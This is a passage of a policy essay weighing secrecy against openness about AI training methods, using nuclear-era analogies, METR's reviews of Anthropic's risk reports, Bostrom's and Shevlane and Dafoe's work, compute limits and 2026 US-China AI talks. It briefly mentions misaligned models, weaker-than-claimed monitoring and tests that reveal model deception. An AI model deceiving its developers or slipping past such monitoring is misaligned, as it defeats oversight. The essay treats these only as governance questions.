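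Weights are easier to protect than training methods. A company can keep weights on a few secure servers, while its methods are in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security for methods, without taking a position on which methods companies should keep secret. The two lowest levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as encrypting laptops and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The fourth, meant to stop most operations by leading intelligence agencies, includes strict rules on foreign travel and requires employees to report relationships. At the fifth, employees work only in isolated buildings, have security clearances and may have to live on site.

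The fifth level of the RAND scheme is similar to wartime Los Alamos, which AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) uses to introduce the problem of protecting model weights. Security at Los Alamos failed to catch Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall or David Greenglass. The RAND scheme relies heavily on dividing information so that no insider knows everything. Dividing information this way might have limited the damage done by Fuchs, who understood both implosion and the separation of uranium.

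Dividing information can also hurt research, as Bothe's ignorance of the boron in his graphite suggests. Safety researchers could have similar trouble, since someone trying to explain a model's bad behaviour may need to know how other teams trained it. Slower research would therefore offset some of the time gained through strict security. If security extended a lead from seven months to ten but slowed safety research by 30 per cent, researchers would get seven months' worth of work done either way.

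It makes sense to protect weights most strictly, because a leak of weights would be the greatest loss and restricting access to them would disrupt fewer people's work. Methods are harder to judge. Ord's and Aschenbrenner's recommendations are compatible, since a company can guard its methods while working on safety from the beginning. A company that does both loses less if a secret gets out earlier than expected.

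### Can outsiders check what they cannot see?

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes. During the war, Vannevar Bush told the atomic scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord calls this a large mistake, because much of the most insightful thinking about policy came from the scientists. Groves forecast a long American atomic monopoly, and after the war secrecy kept his critics from citing the facts that might have refuted him.

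AI companies' safety claims also rest partly on evidence that they don't publish. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The non-profit evaluation group METR read an internal version, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published its findings in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

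A second assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reported that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." This is the usual argument for keeping training methods secret, and it may well be true of some of the evidence. But the redactions left the public with METR's main conclusions and little means of checking them.

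Some of the differences between Anthropic's public and private accounts would have been of little use to a rival. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) notes that the public report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic could have expressed this uncertainty in public without describing any method. The uncertainty mattered to readers because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

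Defenders of secrecy can reply that reviewers can examine evidence without publishing it. METR learned about the weaker monitoring because Anthropic had shown it the withheld examples. Such access is becoming more common. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

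*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and some of its staff have close social ties to people at those companies. Anthropic can also withdraw the access it has granted, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. The October review lends this objection some support, since Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. But Anthropic removed nothing from that review, and METR published criticism of the company, so the arrangement had some value even without legal power behind it.

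Private access still leaves the public relying on one group's judgement. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a good reason to let other experts see it. A legal right of access for several independent teams would address both this problem and Gyges's objection. Each team would add people who might leak, but Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that thousands of people at the laboratories already had access to the most important secrets. A few dozen carefully chosen reviewers would therefore add little to the risk.

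## Would openness about training methods make rivalry safer?

Reviewers with private access can reassure the public, but not a rival government that has to guess what American laboratories are building. Bohr proposed openness between rivals to address that kind of fear. Whether his argument extends to training methods depends on what a developer discloses. It could tell others that a capability exists, how dangerous it is, how to make it safe, or how to build it.

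| What a developer discloses | Example from the bomb | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| That a capability exists | News of a weapon of unusual destructive force | News that an unreleased model has found weaknesses in encryption |
| How dangerous it is | The size of the explosion and the effects of fallout | Results of tests for hacking skill or misalignment |
| How to make it safe | Locks that prevent unauthorised use | Ways of monitoring a model or training it to refuse |
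| How to build it | Implosion | The reinforcement learning procedure in DeepSeek's R1 paper |

Bohr's argument most directly supports telling rivals that a capability exists and how dangerous it is. He expected governments that knew nothing of each other's work to prepare for the worst, and he wanted them to discuss the danger first. His argument gives the least support to disclosing how to build the capability, which he left for a later, binding agreement. The United States and China have no such agreement on AI. He offers little guidance on sharing safety methods, because nobody had built a bomb by 1944.

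Even the news that a capability exists can help a rival, as the release of o1 helped DeepSeek. A company reveals a model's capabilities by selling it, so the choice of whether to disclose them arises mainly with unreleased models. A private message to another government, which is what Bohr had in mind, would at least not alert every other developer. Information about a model's dangers usually helps rivals less. A company can report that a model broke into a test network without explaining how it trained the model, although a detailed account of the attack could help criminals.

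### Bostrom on openness and competition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew similar distinctions before the leading companies became secretive. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good, but worried that openness about code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could lead to a closer race to build very advanced AI.

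If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them come close to the front. A leader that is barely ahead cannot stop without losing its lead. Bostrom imagines a system that is finished except for six months of work on controlling it. A developer with a seven-month lead could do that work and still be first, but one with a three-month lead would have to skip half of it or be overtaken by a less careful rival. A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system slower or less capable, even temporary ones. The more developers are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

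He also worried that a general move towards openness would leave less time to solve the control problem. Safety research was already fairly open, so openness would speed up other AI research more.

However, openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI, which Elon Musk gave as a reason for founding OpenAI. Some people also hope that many AI systems of similar ability would hold one another in check if one went wrong. Bostrom doubts this, partly because developers who share code and algorithms may build systems with the same flaw.

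His case against publishing methods is persuasive if the leader would use a longer lead to work on safety. If it would use the extra months to make its models more powerful or to sell more of them, publication reduces safety much less. Publication also does less harm when the lead is already short. When he was writing in 2017, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and he was asking what slightly more openness would do. For companies that now publish almost nothing about training, returning to the habits of 2017 would be a much bigger step, with larger benefits and harms.

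Sharing safety techniques may also carry risks. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, as Bostrom feared. In the same model, investing in safety can increase overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. A developer that receives a rival's monitoring method might therefore feel safe enough to release a system it would otherwise have held back. This seems a reason to watch what developers do with shared safety methods, but a weak reason to withhold them.

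### Software flaws, AI methods and bomb physics

Bostrom was mainly concerned with the race. Researchers who publish risky work often argue instead that people need to understand a threat to protect themselves from it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) trace much of this reasoning to computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped publish the first full-size copy of GPT-2, told them that OpenAI's delay of several months was too long, since people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before disclosing them.

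They ask several questions about any research that someone could misuse. Publication helps attackers more if they would not have found the knowledge themselves and can easily apply it. Publication helps defenders more if an effective defence exists, if more people work on that defence as a result, and if it is easy to spread. The table applies the main questions to the three fields.

| | Software flaw | AI method | Bomb physics |
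|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful | Some governments might, but most attackers would not | A government with good laboratories might, given time |
| What else do they need? | Sometimes very little | Compute, data and engineers | Fissile material and the plants to make it |
| Is there a defence? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Sometimes, but it may require people to change their habits | No adequate one |
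| How does the defence spread? | Often by automatic update | Slowly and at some cost | Shelters give only minor protection |

Publishing a software flaw is therefore often sensible once the maker has had time to repair it. Nuclear engineering is close to the opposite case. Shevlane and Dafoe imagine someone publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. This would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but would hardly have helped them protect their own, because a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a stronger bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe add that basic facts about the size of explosions and the threat of fallout would help defenders. Describing the danger could therefore do some good even for nuclear weapons, where publishing methods was most dangerous.

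AI methods fall between these cases. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no software patch can fix. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but using it widely could mean monitoring private calls and raising many false alarms. Attackers can also train their systems to evade detectors. The developers of Grover, a model for writing fake news, ran its articles through their detector and found that the ones that got past it were harder to detect afterwards.

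They tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and faster science, which might outweigh the harm. They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because every researcher in a field could make it. They suggest asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Joliot's group could have asked that question in April 1939, when its members feared that others would publish first.

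Publishing research most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A scientific insight mainly helps strong developers who were close to finding it. Code helps less skilled developers, and model weights help people who could not have paid for the training. Publishing a leading company's training method would therefore most help the few rivals with enough chips to use it. These are also the developers whose competition worried Bostrom.

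Their analysis deals mainly with deliberate misuse, whereas much of the concern about training methods is that a developer might build a dangerous system by accident. An appendix suggests applying the same questions to accidents, except that the remedy is to fix the technology itself. Outside researchers can do this more easily when they know how a developer trained its model, so publication probably protects better against accidents than against fraud. But publication also lets other developers build the system immediately, and some may not wait for the fix.

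### Sharing the lock without the bomb

Governments have tried to share safety knowledge about nuclear weapons while keeping their designs secret. The best-known example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from setting off a weapon without authorisation. American laboratories developed the first ones around 1960. An unauthorised explosion in the Soviet Union could have started a war as easily as one in the United States, so the Americans had an interest in the Soviets having such locks too.

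Ding (2024) compares four cases in *Keep your enemies safer* to examine why the United States shared some nuclear safety and security technologies with other nuclear powers but withheld others.

| Country | Period | Technology | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared it |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld it |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld it |
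| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared it |

He explains that the technology itself affects how safely a country can share it. Someone can explain the basic idea of a coded lock without saying anything about the bomb it is attached to. More advanced locks are part of the weapon's internal design, so helping another country install them would require specialists from both sides to share know-how, and either side might reveal how its weapons work. Ding finds that this is feasible when scientists have already built trust through extensive technical cooperation, as American and Russian scientists did in the 1990s.

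Four cases cannot settle the question, because politics changed along with the technology. The United States was on much better terms with Russia in the 1990s than it had been with the Soviet Union, and that might explain much of the cooperation, whatever the complexity of the technology. The early Soviet case is the most useful for AI because it shows that two hostile governments could share a simple safety idea at the height of the Cold War.

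Some AI safety ideas are just as simple. A developer can recommend using a second model to check the first one's actions, or describe a test that revealed deception, without disclosing much about training. But a full account of how a company trains a model to behave well may also explain how it trains a model to follow complicated instructions, which makes the model more useful as well as safer. Sharing evidence from a model's private reasoning raises a similar problem because rivals can train on that reasoning, which is partly why Anthropic encrypts it. The Americans did not face this difficulty in the same form because a nuclear lock did not make a bomb more powerful.

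Ding's finding suggests starting with safety ideas that need little explanation and using them to build contacts between American and Chinese researchers. If the researchers waited until they needed to exchange something complicated, they would have to develop trust in a hurry.

### What would replace uranium?

The American consultants of 1946 were willing to share nuclear knowledge because they expected an international body to control the uranium. Anyone who wants to publish AI methods on similar terms has to find something else to control. Most proposals focus on compute. Girish Sastry and colleagues argue that compute, unlike ideas, is a practical target because officials can detect large stocks of chips, count them and deny them to particular buyers, and because very few companies can make the best ones.

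Large training runs still need a great many chips, and the buildings and electricity supply of a site as big as the one OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra are hard to hide. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) concluded that checking an agreement on large-scale training could become about as manageable as checking nuclear agreements was. Governments would first have to prepare, in particular by developing ways for inspectors to check how chips had been used without exposing private data.

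Compute differs from uranium in a way that weakens any fixed limit. A bomb will always need several kilograms of fissile material, but better training methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. If they reduce it to a third each year, and a training run needs N₀ chips today, then after t years the same result needs

N = N₀ ÷ 3ᵗ

with the same kind of chip and the same training time. A result that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 11,000 after two years and 3,700 after three. A treaty that required inspection of every site with more than 50,000 chips would cover the first of these runs and miss the other two. Inspectors could lower the limit every year, but they would soon be visiting ordinary data centres that belong to banks and hospitals. A limit on compute therefore seems better suited to slowing the most advanced systems than to keeping any particular capability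 out of reach permanently.

Publishing each improvement in training methods would let everybody do more with the chips they had, so limits on computing power would go out of date sooner. But inspectors could hardly set sensible limits without knowing how efficient the latest methods were. The 1946 consultants wanted their Authority to research explosives for much the same reason. An AI inspectorate might likewise need confidential access to training methods, which would disclose much less than publication and do less to narrow the gap between rivals.

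Chip inspectors would also face the difficulty that made the consultants reject inspection of nationally owned plants. The same chips can train a dangerous model, run a harmless one or forecast the weather, so inspectors would have to do more than count them. The consultants proposed international ownership of the dangerous plants instead. For AI, that would mean taking over data centres that companies have already built and much of the economy uses, whereas in 1946 the nuclear industry was mostly a few government plants.

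Even a workable scheme would need the agreement of the country that is behind. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They warn that rivals will not consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. This applies directly to compute, because an agreement to freeze both countries at their present levels would preserve an American advantage of about five to one. An equal ceiling would look fairer to China, but the United States would have to stop building, or even switch chips off, while China caught up.

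The study contrasts the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. By then the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable situation would look like and see a benefit in restraint. That view may be too pessimistic about small steps, since nuclear safety ideas were shared before the treaty, but it seems right about anything as ambitious as international control of chips.

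O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", is meant to make restrictions more acceptable by offering something in return. Member countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to countries that stayed out. This might attract countries with no prospect of building leading models. It is less likely to attract China, which has such models and would be joining a club whose rules others had written. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn more broadly that such clubs could divide the world into countries with and without advanced technology, a complaint many governments have also made about the nuclear treaty.

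### What the United States and China said in 2026

The US and China have so far agreed to talk, which is closer to Bohr's first step than to the plan of 1946. After Trump visited China in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published almost identical statements, which ChinaTechNews quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by or in November, and a communication channel for incidents.

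The White House and Chinese statements differ mainly in what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese statement still called the technology AI.

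They disagreed more seriously about regulation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to deal with its security risks and keep it under human control. This reverses the positions of 1946 in one respect, because the country that is ahead now resists international control. Xi's position is also easier for a country that is behind to take, since rules that slowed the leader would help China catch up.

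The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, saying in a television interview that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government had explained how this would work, and that Washington was tightening restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time. Checking such a promise would be much harder than checking a uranium mine, because an inspector cannot tell from looking at a weapon who will decide to fire it, or how carefully.

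The September terms cover risks, benefits and incidents, and do not mention sharing training methods. The incident channel could become the most useful part, because a government that reported an accident with an unreleased model would tell its rival that the model existed and how it could fail. But it would also be admitting a weakness, and the published terms do not require either government to report anything.
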